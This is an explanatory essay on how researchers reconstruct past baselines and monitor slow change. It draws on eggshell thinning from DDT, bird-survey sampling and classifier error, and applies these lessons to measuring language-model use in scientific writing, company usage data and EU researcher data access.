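Ecologists have several ways to reconstruct an earlier state. One is to search archives for things like catch records, photographs and museum specimens, which people kept for other reasons.

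Researchers can use the mud at the bottom of a lake to estimate how acidic the water was before anybody measured it. The mud settles in layers, and each layer holds the glassy shells of diatoms, single-celled algae whose species differ in how much acidity they tolerate. Researchers take a core of the mud, date the layers by the decay of a radioactive form of lead, and estimate the acidity from the diatoms in each layer. The method works only for things that leave durable remains, and burrowing animals can mix the layers.

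A reference site is a place that the suspected cause has not reached. James Karr's index, for example, compares damaged streams with undisturbed ones. But people usually leave a place alone for a reason, such as its being steep, cold or infertile, so it may be a poor guide to what the affected places used to be like. If no reference site exists, researchers can extend an earlier trend into the present, as Kobak and colleagues did for each word in the abstracts they studied, but they must assume that the trend would have continued.

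Reconstructing a past baseline can change what counts as healthy. People in New Zealand considered certain estuaries healthy and were puzzled that young snapper, a food fish, were missing from them. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* reconstructed the species' past habitat and found that snapper had moved away from low-salinity estuaries towards saltier water as the old nursery grounds deteriorated.

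### Peregrine eggs in museum drawers

The best-known recovered baseline in ecology comes from birds' eggs. The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe had noticed that peregrine falcons' eggs kept breaking in the nest. *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (Ratcliffe, 1967) reports that observers found broken eggs at 3 of 109 peregrine nest sites (3%) between 1904 and 1950, but at 47 of 168 (28%) between 1951 and 1966. In most of the later cases, the parents seemed to have destroyed the eggs.

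Nobody had monitored eggshells, but egg collecting had been a popular hobby in Britain. Collectors emptied each egg through a small hole and usually noted where and when they took it. Ratcliffe borrowed old shells from collections and compared them with recent ones. To compare thickness without breaking the shells, he divided each shell's weight in milligrams by its length times its breadth in millimetres. A shell 50 mm long and 40 mm wide that weighs 4 grams scores 4,000 / 2,000 = 2. A thinner shell of the same size scores lower.

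*DDE and birds of prey*, published in Patuxent Research Notes by a US government wildlife laboratory, describes Ratcliffe's graph for the British Isles without Scotland. The points scatter around 2 from about 1900 to 1945, then drop and scatter around 1.5.

Ratcliffe's longer study, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness* (1970), reported average losses in relative shell weight of 19.1% for peregrines, 17.2% for sparrowhawks and 9.9% for golden eagles. In peregrines and sparrowhawks the loss began in 1946–47. That date ruled out many explanations, because a cause had to have appeared at about the same time. The insecticides DDT and lindane came into general use in Britain between 1946 and 1948. Dieldrin and related insecticides, which farmers used from the mid-1950s, could have worsened the loss but could not have started it.

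Shells were also thinnest, and breakages most frequent, where the birds carried the most residues of these chemicals. Ravens, buzzards, guillemots and several other species showed no significant change, so a general change in climate or in the way collectors handled eggs was an unlikely cause. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found the same pattern in the United States, where the shells of three declining birds of prey had thinned by 19% or more, beginning in 1947. As the Field Museum's *Eggshells, DDT, Collections, and Study Design* explains, their argument rested on comparing several species from several regions, as well as old eggs with new.

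The timing could still have been a coincidence, so researchers at Patuxent tested whether DDT thins eggshells. They fed small amounts of it to some ducks and kestrels and gave others the same diet without it. The dosed birds laid eggs with thinner shells. Wild eggs contained even more of the chemical than the amount that had thinned shells in the laboratory, and those with the thinnest shells contained the most.

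British peregrine numbers crashed after 1955, almost ten years after the shells thinned, and Ratcliffe noted that unusually many adults were dying. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (2026) attributes the crash to dieldrin and related pesticides, which farmers put on seed and which built up along the food chain to lethal doses. Without dated shells, biologists could easily have mistaken the thin shells and the adult deaths for a single effect.

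Old collections are biased because collectors did not take eggs at random, and many probably preferred large clutches. But their preferences would have had to change abruptly in 1947 to produce Ratcliffe's step. *Avian eggshell thickness in relation to egg morphometrics* describes a different problem with measuring thickness directly. Shells are thinner towards the ends, so measuring an old shell through a hole away from the middle gives too low a figure. That would make the old shells look more like the new ones and hide part of the thinning.

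### Word rates in a world without chatbots

The archives of written language are far better than the egg collections, with millions of dated texts from before ChatGPT. They show what was normal before, but researchers also need the counterfactual, which is what they would have observed if the suspected cause had been absent. The eggshell index had stayed level for 45 years, so the old average was a good guess at what shells would have weighed in 1967 without pesticides. Vocabulary never stays level for long, so the 2015 average is a poor guess at how people would be writing today without language models.

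In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) counted how often 38 marker words appeared in the main text of 207,111 astronomy papers first posted between January 2015 and June 2026.

Like Liang and colleagues, they treat the texts as a mixture of assisted and unassisted writing, and estimate the assisted share that best fits the word counts. The expected number of marker words in an unassisted paper is its length times a background rate, which can differ between branches of astronomy and drift over the years. For an assisted paper, this expected number is multiplied by a further factor, the excess.

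Saad and Ting can't work out the share of assisted papers from word counts alone, because many papers with slightly more marker words than usual can raise the average as much as a few papers full of them. They therefore rely on papers whose status they know or can safely assume. About 106,000 papers from before 2020 supply the background rate. To estimate how much assistance raises that rate, they use 392 papers whose authors state that they used a language model, nearly always to polish grammar or style. These contain marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the background rate. When Saad and Ting left out the declared papers and ran their model on ten neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", it classed 57% of papers as assisted, a meaningless result because those words don't indicate assistance.

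They also let the excess vary over time, and it fell from 3.5 in 2023 to 1.5 in 2026. If they had kept it fixed, they could have mistaken a fading trace for falling use, a risk with any indicator that weakens.

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nobody has been able to observe how often astronomers would write "crucial" if chatbots did not exist. Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about this background rate. The marker words were already becoming more common before 2020, and if that rise continued in a straight line, authors had help from a language model with 54% of the 2025 papers, with a statistical error of 8 points either way. If the background rate stopped rising in 2020, the figure is up to 26 points higher, or about 80%. If the background rate drifted only as much as the neutral words did, the figure is between these two.

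A simplified calculation shows why more papers would not help. Suppose that marker words appear 20 times per 10,000 words in all recent papers and 30 times in papers known to be assisted. The assisted share is then

share = (20 − background) / (30 − background)

If the background is 10, the share is 10/20, or a half. If the background is 15, the share is 5/15, or a third. Another million papers would make the 20 more precise, and more declarations would do the same for the 30, but neither would show whether the background is 10 or 15. The uncertainty also grows as the trace fades, because a small error in the background changes the share a lot when assisted and unassisted papers are nearly alike.

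Saad and Ting treat the straight line as the cautious choice. It is the most cautious of their three assumptions, but it doesn't give a true minimum. If the background rose faster after 2020 than before, for example because more authors were writing in a second language or picking up words from what they read, the real share is below 54%. Treating everything before ChatGPT as unassisted, instead of everything before 2020, changed the estimate by only 4 points, which is reassuring.

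The declared papers are another source of uncertainty, because authors who disclose using a model may write differently from those who don't disclose it. The estimate rises by 22 points if the declared papers contain marker words at twice the rate of the undeclared ones, and falls by 4 if they contain them at half the rate. The estimate for 2025 never dropped below 36% in any version they ran. It seems safe to conclude that authors used models in a large share of that year's papers, but "more than half" depends on the choice of counterfactual. The growth from 20% in 2024 to 87% in the first half of 2026 is hard to doubt, though both figures use the straight-line assumption.

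A baseline can also go wrong because papers get longer. An older method, which checks only whether a paper contains a given word, estimated assisted writing at 47% for 2025 on the same astronomy papers. But it gave 51% for the neutral words, because papers had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, which made any word more likely to appear.

### Forty-four years of one conference

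Many people suspect that chatbots have made academic prose dense and uniform. A proper test needs a record that begins well before ChatGPT, to show how the prose was already changing. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers from every meeting of CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers, from 1982 to 2026. Authors submit in September for the following year, so the 2024 papers were the first that ChatGPT could have helped to write.

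The prose was getting harder to read well before that. On the Flesch scale, where a lower score means a harder text, papers scored between 35 and 40 for the first 25 years, then fell to 32.3 in 2020 and 28.3 in 2023. The share of long words departed from its earlier trend in 2021, in papers submitted in September 2020. Anyone with data only from 2022 onwards would have blamed chatbots for the whole decline in readability.

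The longer record is also consistent with some influence from chatbots. Reading ease fell by 4 points between 2020 and 2023 and by nearly 10 between 2023 and 2026. The average word grew from 5.3 to 5.4 letters in the first period and to 5.8 in the second. When Kosch and colleagues compared 2021–2023 with 2024–2026, 12 of their 14 main measures had changed more than between any earlier pair of three-year periods. The drift began before authors could use language models, but most of the recent change came afterwards.

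Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated the drift. That is plausible, but their data can't separate the models' effect from the effects of other changes. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, just when the long words began to spread. The conference also nearly tripled in size and attracted new authors, and some of the jump in 2026 may come from how the publisher produced that year's files.

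The history of CHI titles is relevant to the astronomy estimate. Other researchers had listed 15 verbs they regarded as signs of AI in titles. The median share of CHI titles containing at least one of these verbs was 1.6% from 1990 to 2018, but the share reached 6.0% in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A monitor who extrapolated a straight line from the earlier years would not have predicted that rise and would have attributed it to AI.

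Old texts, like old eggs, need careful handling when they are used to establish what was normal. In one early version of the analysis, papers seemed to share fewer phrases in the latest years. This happened because the software had read the publisher's copyright notice as part of the text in most of the sampled papers from 2020 but in only 6% of those from 2019. Dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI, seem to be missing from texts from the 1980s because scanning software turned them into hyphens.

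### Traces of a first language

People who write in a second language tend to keep habits from their first, such as leaving out "a" or "the". If writing tools remove those habits, a program should become less accurate at guessing an author's native language. To look for this loss, Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two language models to guess which of eight groups an author belonged to, including American and British English speakers. They tested the models on abstracts from papers about language technology.

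The two programs were correct 73% and 72% of the time on abstracts from 2015 or earlier, 65% and 63% on those from 2016 to 2022, and 63% and 59% on those from 2023 to 2025. The larger drop therefore came before chatbots, around the time much better machine translation became available. The later drop was not statistically significant.

That doesn't show that chatbots had no effect. The test used only 400 abstracts per period, 50 from each group, so chance alone could shift the difference between two periods by about 7 points either way, and a second drop as large as the first could have gone unnoticed. Utami and Sasano also had to infer each author's native language from name and workplace. Japanese authors became much harder to recognise, while Chinese authors did not.

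### Does AI make writing more alike?

The evidence that language models make people's writing and ideas more alike comes mostly from experiments, several of which Kosch and colleagues review. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model's help produced more similar essays. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made the stories more alike, and Anderson and colleagues found a similar effect on ideas when people brainstormed with a model. On a larger scale, Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models preserved the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

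Utami and Sasano also had language models rewrite the abstracts. They scored the guesses about authors' linguistic backgrounds on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false matches. For the oldest abstracts, rewriting lowered the score from about 0.72 to between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the models involved, so it clearly can erase many signs of an author's background. Guesses for the real abstracts of 2023 to 2025 still scored about 0.6.

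Kosch and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that language models shrink linguistic diversity, because the vocabulary of CHI papers became more varied. One standard measure of variety rose 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. But it measures variety within each paper, not the similarity between papers that homogenization refers to. If a thousand authors who used to repeat "show" all switch to the same mixture of "demonstrate", "highlight", "reveal" and "underscore", each paper becomes more varied even though the papers become more alike.

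The study's only measure that compares papers directly is the share of four-word phrases that occur in at least two of a fixed number of papers. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade before 2021, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small and started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. This is better evidence against a large effect on CHI papers than the growing vocabulary is, although papers could still become more alike in their sentence structure or research questions without sharing more four-word phrases.

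The experiments and the published record can also differ because they involve different amounts of AI. In an experiment, a model may rewrite whole texts, whereas a researcher may use one for two paragraphs and then edit the result. New authors also bring new habits to a growing conference, which could offset some convergence. An experiment can compare texts written with and without the model at the same time, but the CHI study can compare today's papers only with earlier ones, which were already changing. On present evidence, language models can make writing more alike, but it is still unknown how much they have done so in published work.

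### What to record now

*Long-term changes in eggshell thickness in Peregrine Falcons Falco peregrinus in Sweden* (Falk, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compares Swedish shells from 1964 to 2023 with eggs that collectors took between 1865 and 1945. Shells from the 1960s to the 1980s were on average 16% thinner than the old ones, and those from the 2020s were still 6% thinner. Falk and colleagues want shell collecting to continue because it is inexpensive and new chemicals in the environment may also affect shells.

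The collectors had kept the shells themselves, so Ratcliffe could measure something they had not been interested in. A text archive should keep whole texts, not only word counts, and date every version. Saad and Ting had only the latest version of each paper, so a 2019 paper that its authors revised in 2024 could bring chatbot-era wording into the supposedly unassisted years. Authors' own records of when they used a model would also help, and the word lists need them too. A few thousand papers with such records would improve the astronomy estimate more than another hundred thousand without them. The archive should also include dated samples of model output, because companies withdraw old models.

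Handwritten exam scripts from before November 2022 are the closest equivalent, for unaided skill, to a collection of old eggs. Universities and exam boards usually destroy scripts after a few years, so any that survive are worth keeping. Examiners could mark old and new answers to the same questions together, without knowing the dates, so that a gradual change in marking standards isn't mistaken for a change in students' skill. Where no old scripts exist, a test in 2026 would still give a much better baseline than one in 2030, provided the testers record how much each person already uses AI and don't describe the result as the natural level.

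People who do not yet use AI are the equivalent of reference sites, and in some fields they are becoming scarce. If the 87% figure for astronomy in early 2026 is right, it is already late to look for astronomers who write without AI. Some schools, trades and language communities will adopt these tools later, so researchers could measure their writing and skills now and again after adoption. These groups also read AI-influenced text, and they differ from early adopters in other ways, which complicates any comparison, but their baseline can only be measured before they adopt the tools.

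## Deciding where and whom to measure

Nobody can test a whole population every year, so anyone who wants to record people's current writing and skills has to choose whom to measure. Ecologists make the same choice about land when they count birds at a limited number of places and draw conclusions about a whole country. If they choose the places poorly, those conclusions can be wrong even when the counts are accurate.

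Choosing sites at random is safest, because it gives every part of the region a known chance of entering the sample. A random draw can still miss a rare habitat, so many programmes use a stratified sample. They divide the region into strata such as marsh, farmland and forest, draw sites at random within each, and weight the results by area. If marsh covers 5% of the region but contains 30% of the sites, the marsh results still get only 5% of the weight in the regional average.

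Long-running monitoring networks usually return to the same sites. One wood may hold twice as many birds as the next, so if surveyors visited a different wood every year, that difference could look like a change over time. The networks also follow a protocol that sets the season, time of day and length of each count. Fixed sites can become unrepresentative, for example when a landowner spares a wood because scientists visit it, so some programmes replace a portion of their sites each year.

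### Counting birds from the road

Volunteers have run the North American Breeding Bird Survey in much the same way since 1966. On one morning a year, usually in June, an experienced birdwatcher sets out half an hour before sunrise along a fixed route of about 39 km. The birdwatcher makes 50 evenly spaced stops and spends three minutes at each counting every bird heard, or seen within 400 metres. The organisers placed the routes at random within blocks of land, so popular birdwatching spots are no more likely to be included than other places.

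The routes have to follow roads, so the survey covers roadless mountains and wetlands poorly. This matters less for estimating a trend than for estimating a total, as long as roadsides change at the same pace as the land behind them. If people build houses along the road while the forest behind stays intact, the survey will exaggerate the decline of forest birds.

The observers also change, and newer volunteers have on average counted more birds than the people they replaced, which can make a stable population seem to grow. Volunteers tend to count fewer birds in their first year on a route than in later years. The survey's analysts therefore use statistical models that allow for differences between observers and treat each person's first year separately.

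Records that people collect without a sampling plan are more plentiful but harder to interpret. On eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and the National Audubon Society launched in 2002, anyone can submit a list of the birds they saw, anywhere and at any time. Birdwatchers mostly go to places that are near home or where they expect to see something good.

Suppose a bird species appears on 80% of the lists from nature reserves and on 20% of the lists from elsewhere. If half of one year's lists come from reserves, the species appears on 50% of all lists. Ten years later, the project has attracted many beginners who watch birds in their gardens, and only a quarter of the lists come from reserves. The species now appears on 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35% of lists, even though its population has not declined.

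Differences in effort can mislead in the same way, because a two-hour walk produces a longer list than ten minutes at a window. eBird therefore has observers record how long they watched, how far they walked and whether they listed every species they could identify. If a list is complete, an analyst can treat a missing species as one the observer did not find, and can compare the list with others made with similar effort in similar places. Analysts still cannot recover information about places that nobody visited.

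### How many did the observers miss?

Ecologists estimate detection probability by visiting each site more than once within a short period, while the same animals are probably still there. Suppose surveyors visit 100 ponds twice in one spring and listen for one species of frog. They hear it at 42 ponds: 18 on both visits, 12 only on the first and 12 only on the second.

On the second visit they heard the frog at 30 ponds, and at 18 of those they had also heard it the first time. The estimated chance of detecting the frog on a single visit to a pond where it lives is therefore 18/30 = 0.6. The chance of missing it twice is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so two visits should find it at 84% of its ponds. If the 42 ponds where they heard it are 84% of the total, the frog lives at 42 / 0.84 = 50 ponds.

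Ten years later there is a busy road nearby. The surveyors hear the frog on both visits at 8 ponds and on only one visit at 24 (12 each time), for a total of 32. The raw count has dropped by almost a quarter. But the detection probability is now 8/20 = 0.4, so the surveyors find the frog at 64% of its ponds over two visits, and the estimated number of occupied ponds is again 32 / 0.64 = 50. The frogs are as widespread as before but harder to hear.

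The calculation assumes that frogs don't move in or out between visits, that nobody mistakes another species for them, and that they are equally easy to hear everywhere. If some ponds have very quiet frogs, surveyors will tend to miss them both times and the estimate will be too low. Surveyors for the Breeding Bird Survey visit each route only once a year, so they can't use this method in its basic form, and their counts are best treated as an index of abundance.

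For AI, two ways of detecting use could replace two visits. A university might ask students whether a chatbot helped with an essay and also check the essays for marker words such as "delve". But students who falsely deny using a chatbot probably also delete these words. Both methods would then detect the same students, so the university would overestimate its detection rate and underestimate how many students use AI.

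### Filters that had been collecting DNA for years

Setting up a new monitoring network is expensive, and sometimes an existing one already collects what researchers need. Many countries run air-quality stations, which pull air through a filter so that a laboratory can measure the particles and metals caught on it. In 2023 Littlefair and colleagues tested filters from a station in south-west London and another in rural Scotland for environmental DNA, and found traces of more than 180 kinds of plants, fungi and animals, including badgers, little owls and smooth newts. The stations had fixed sites and a standard protocol, although nobody had designed them to record wildlife.

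Other tests of airborne DNA show how far such lists can be trusted. *From air to insight*, a 2025 review of the methods, describes a comparison in which air samples contained DNA from every species that camera traps had photographed nearby, as well as species the cameras had missed. In a botanical garden, however, researchers identified only 67 of the 1,585 plant species from air samples, perhaps because many were not releasing pollen. At a zoo, researchers detected species up to hundreds of metres away, as well as animals used in the feed. A list of DNA therefore doesn't show whether each animal was alive or how many there were. Results from two stations also can't show how well the method would work across a continent.

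Old filters that have been kept are especially useful because, like the old eggshells, they can supply a baseline that nobody planned. *Airborne eDNA captures three decades of ecosystem biodiversity* (2025) points out that DNA in archived material may preserve a record of ecosystems that have since changed irrevocably.

Researchers could reuse existing skill-testing networks in this way. The OECD's PISA study tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science under supervision, in most countries at 150 or more schools with about 40 pupils each. It began in 2000, long before chatbots were widely used. PISA draws new schools each time, so it can't track a particular school, and it doesn't test adults. Adding questions about AI use would still cost far less than building a new test.

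### The instruments available for AI

Several existing sources could serve as sensors for slow side effects, and each leaves out different people.

| Instrument | What it records | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | What people ask one company's AI system to do | Users of other systems, people who never use AI, and whatever users do after they close the chat |
| Household surveys | Whether people say they use AI, with their age, job and income | People who refuse to answer, hide their use or don't realise that a product contains AI |
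| Business surveys | Whether managers say that their firm uses AI | Tools that staff use without telling their employer |
| Payroll records | Hiring and pay by age and occupation | Many freelancers, unpaid trainees and any sign of who uses AI |
| School records | Marks, test scores and attendance | Adults, and skills that schools don't test |
| Public text | The wording of papers, reviews and posts | Private writing, most speech and people who don't publish |

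Only the provider logs contain what people asked and what the system answered, but they also miss more use than any other source. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. A law firm that runs such a model on its own computers leaves no record with the developer. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a thousand lawyers while another is never used. A cloud company that hosts the model may know how much computing the firm buys, but not necessarily what its lawyers use it for.

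People who never use AI can still feel its effects. Stein and Dunlop list them as a separate group, alongside the companies that host models, the companies that build applications and the people who use them. One example is a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot may never have opened one, and the chatbot's logs will contain no record of the translator. A random sample of households would include such people, although many would not know that AI had anything to do with their trouble.

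### What the companies publish

The two best-known public series on the use of AI come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes conversations with the company's model, Claude. Earlier editions each sampled conversations from seven days, whereas the June edition samples some every day. Daily sampling matters because use varies with the date and the day of the week. Personal matters made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, Americans' conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anyone comparing one week in April with one week in May could have mistaken the effect of the deadline for a trend, just as a birdwatcher who counted at dawn and later at noon could mistake the effect of the hour for a change in the number of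 birds.

Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 respondents to samples of their sessions. This is a step towards measuring exposure and effect in the same people, but Anthropic acknowledges that the sample is not representative. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the weeks it studied. This makes each person's pattern of use easier to estimate but removes light users, who would have been a useful comparison group. Of the remaining respondents, 68% reported learning more with AI, though Anthropic points out that people can report this while their skills decline.

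OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers more people but not all of the company's customers. It draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and includes the free and paid plans that individuals manage themselves. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

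This exclusion could create a false trend. In February, Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported on an earlier release, based on 100,000 conversations from consumer accounts, in which work-related messaging declined steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. People may have turned to ChatGPT more for private matters, or they may have moved their work to other accounts. An accountant whose employer buys a company subscription will probably ask work questions there and keep the personal account for things like recipes. The accountant may then use AI more at work than before, while the consumer data would show less work use. As with the bird lists from reserves and gardens, the mixture of sources has changed, but here the outside analyst can't see the conversations that moved.

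Axios also noted that a shift to personal use could help OpenAI's new advertising business. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the published data under an open licence. But OpenAI chooses which analyses its staff run on the logs. An outsider can reanalyse a table of topics by month, but can't check whether people who began by requesting explanations now request finished answers unless OpenAI has published those data too.

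Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot with outside researchers from a laboratory at Stanford, one at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. The researchers never read the conversations and received only categories and percentages.

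The contracts let Anthropic review the research only for users' privacy, information that could help people misuse the system, company secrets and accuracy. The groups could publish inconvenient results. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories, mostly to avoid showing how users had got round its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones. These terms are fairly generous, though a less scrupulous company could use the right to review accuracy to dispute unwelcome findings.

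The pilot is more limited than its contracts suggest. Anthropic selected the three groups, describes the work as slow and resource-intensive, and has not decided whether it can expand the programme. Two months of conversations also can't show a slow change. To find out whether people become more dependent on Claude, a researcher would have to follow the same users for years and measure how they manage without it.

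### Polluters also measure themselves

Environmental regulators commonly have polluters measure their own pollution. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which specifies what substances the operator must measure, how often and by what method. The operator takes the samples, pays for them and sends the results to the regulator. Inspectors can take their own samples, the reports are open to the public, and an operator who knowingly falsifies one commits a crime.

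AI companies measure their own systems much as factories sample their own discharges, but without a permit that requires it. Each company chooses what to measure, changes the method when it likes and can stop publishing at any time. The companies also use different definitions, so nobody can add their figures together the way a river authority can add the discharges of two factories.

Even a legal duty to measure doesn't guarantee honest figures. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to test their emissions. In a 2013 paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported an experiment that compared this system with an alternative. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, as usual, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but independent checks found that 59% did. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors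 at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Anthropic's pilot has independent researchers but lacks two of these safeguards, since the company chose the researchers and nobody outside it could recheck the readings against the conversations.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, wanted governments to set the goals of monitoring and keep its core data and tools in public hands. Otherwise, they predicted, the private sector would fund monitoring that served narrow commercial interests. Clark was already at Anthropic, which now publishes one of the two main series. But Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to study products as an ordinary customer could, and expressly did not ask for privileged access to company information,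 so their proposal would not have opened the logs either.

### What European law gives researchers

The European Union has gone further. Its Digital Services Act sets special duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and it has until January 2027 to comply.

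It is unclear whether this covers ordinary conversations. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If regulators or courts reject that reading, researchers may be able to study how ChatGPT selects news sources but not how people come to rely on it for comfort.

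The law provides two kinds of access. Article 40(12) gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, a right to data that anyone can see on the service. On a social network that means millions of public posts, but conversations with a chatbot are private, so this right will probably yield little there. Article 40(4) lets "vetted" researchers request internal data. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access for researchers* (2025), these researchers must, among other things, belong to a research institution, study the systemic risks named in the law or the measures against them, and make their results available to the public free of charge.

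The named risks include harm to minors, to mental and physical well-being, to fundamental rights and to elections. Emotional dependence on a chatbot fits that list fairly well, but a programmer's declining ability to find bugs without help and a shortage of jobs for beginners do not obviously fit.

Researchers have also struggled to get data from the platforms the law already covers. In autumn 2025, in the first week of the new access rules, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, a Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). One team that wanted data from TikTok describes its rejection in DSA Observatory's *If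 at first you don't succeed* (2026). After around 80 working days, the Irish regulator found fault with five of the application's seven points, including data security and the researchers' independence from commercial interests.

Delays like these may shorten as regulators and researchers gain practice. But the designation covers only ChatGPT, so it will not help anyone study rival chatbots or open-weight models, and the data will come from people who use the service.

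### A fixed panel of schools, clinics and firms

The closest counterpart to a bird survey's fixed routes would be a panel of places that researchers visit every year, regardless of which AI system, if any, people there use. A national statistics office could draw schools, clinics and firms at random within strata such as region, size and income, and record people's exposure to AI and its possible effects at each. In schools, pupils would report how they use AI and take a supervised test without it. In clinics, doctors would assess a set of past cases with their AI tools switched off. Firms would report how many beginners they hire and what work they give them. Participants would have to consent, and the office would have to keep their answers from teachers and employers.

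For the same number of pupils, it is better to test a few in many schools than many in a few, because pupils at one school tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of unrelated pupils who would give an equally precise average:

effective size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *n* is the total number of pupils, *m* the number at each school and ρ the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Suppose ρ is 0.2. With 150 schools and 50 pupils at each, the 7,500 pupils give about as much information as 7,500 / 10.8, or about 690, independently sampled pupils. With 300 schools and 25 pupils at each, that figure rises to about 1,290. Measuring the same schools each time also helps in estimating a trend, because comparing each school with its own past cancels out lasting differences between schools.

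Adding schools also raises the cost. If a test costs €40 per pupil and each school needs €3,000 for a coordinator, the first design costs €750,000 a year and the second €1.2 million, not counting the salaries of the people who run the study. These prices are assumptions, but a country could plausibly pay for such a panel. Clinics would be harder to recruit. Testing ten doctors for two hours at each of fifty clinics would take 1,000 hours of doctors' time every year.

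A panel could also change what it measures. A headteacher who expects inspectors to test pupils' unaided writing every May might arrange extra practice in April. The office could check for this by also testing a few randomly chosen new schools each year. A growing gap between them and the panel schools would show that the panel had become untypical. Schools where pupils rely heavily on chatbots might also be the most reluctant to join. Firms close and merge, and a panel that follows only the survivors will miss any that AI drives out of business. The office would therefore have to record why each firm left the panel and replace it with another drawn at random from the same industry.

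## Using classifiers to read the records

Examiners could mark the tests from a panel of schools by hand, but nobody could listen to everything a network of microphones records or read a million chatbot conversations. A classifier has to sort that material first. Every classifier makes mistakes. Researchers can measure a steady error rate and allow for it, but if the rate changes, the records may show a trend that never happened or hide a real one.

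### From a recording to a species name

BirdNET, the program that picked out the wrens around Ithaca, cuts a recording into three-second pieces and turns each into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along the bottom, pitch up the side and loudness shown as brightness. A song appears as a pattern of lines and blotches. A neural network then gives each of the more than 6,000 species it covers a score between 0 and 1. If the user enters the place and the week of the year, the program leaves out species that are unlikely to be there. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.8, and counts every higher score as a detection.

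*Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) explains that the scores have no unit. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the bird was there. A higher score generally means a more reliable detection, but how much more reliable depends on the species. At 0.8, nearly all the detections of one species may be right, while most detections of another may be wrong because a more common bird sounds like it.

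Ecologists can turn a classifier's scores into probabilities by listening to a sample of detections and working out what share were correct at each score. These probabilities hold only for conditions like those in the sample. Suppose that in May a microphone yields 100 wren detections with scores near 0.8, of which 90 are wrens and 10 are a similar bird. In December the wrens sing a tenth as often and the other bird sings as much as before. Only 9 of the 19 detections are then wrens, so the same score means a 47% chance of a wren instead of 90%.

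### Checking the program by ear

*Automated bird sound classifications of long-duration recordings* (Cole, Michel and colleagues, 2022) compared BirdNET with human annotation for 13 species that breed in north-western California. BirdNET found 90% of the species that a person had heard when its threshold was low, and 65% when it was high. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was above 70% for nine of the 13 species but 29% for the worst.

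Cole and colleagues also tested whether these errors changed the ecological conclusions. They fitted models of where each species lives, once with people's annotations of nine-minute recordings and once with BirdNET's detections. The results were similar, but BirdNET needed 87-minute recordings to rival the human annotations. The extra minutes add little work because software analyzes them.

A larger test used more than 150,000 hours of sound from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and the Brazilian Amazon. With a threshold of 0.80, BirdNET produced 627,995 detections of 379 species. The ecologists listened to 50 detections of each species that had enough of them and adjusted the thresholds. Precision then exceeded 90% for 109 of 136 species. BirdNET detected some species reliably in several regions and others in only one.

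A check of 50 detections is quick but rough. If 45 are correct, the best estimate of precision is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The check also gives no information about the calls the program missed.

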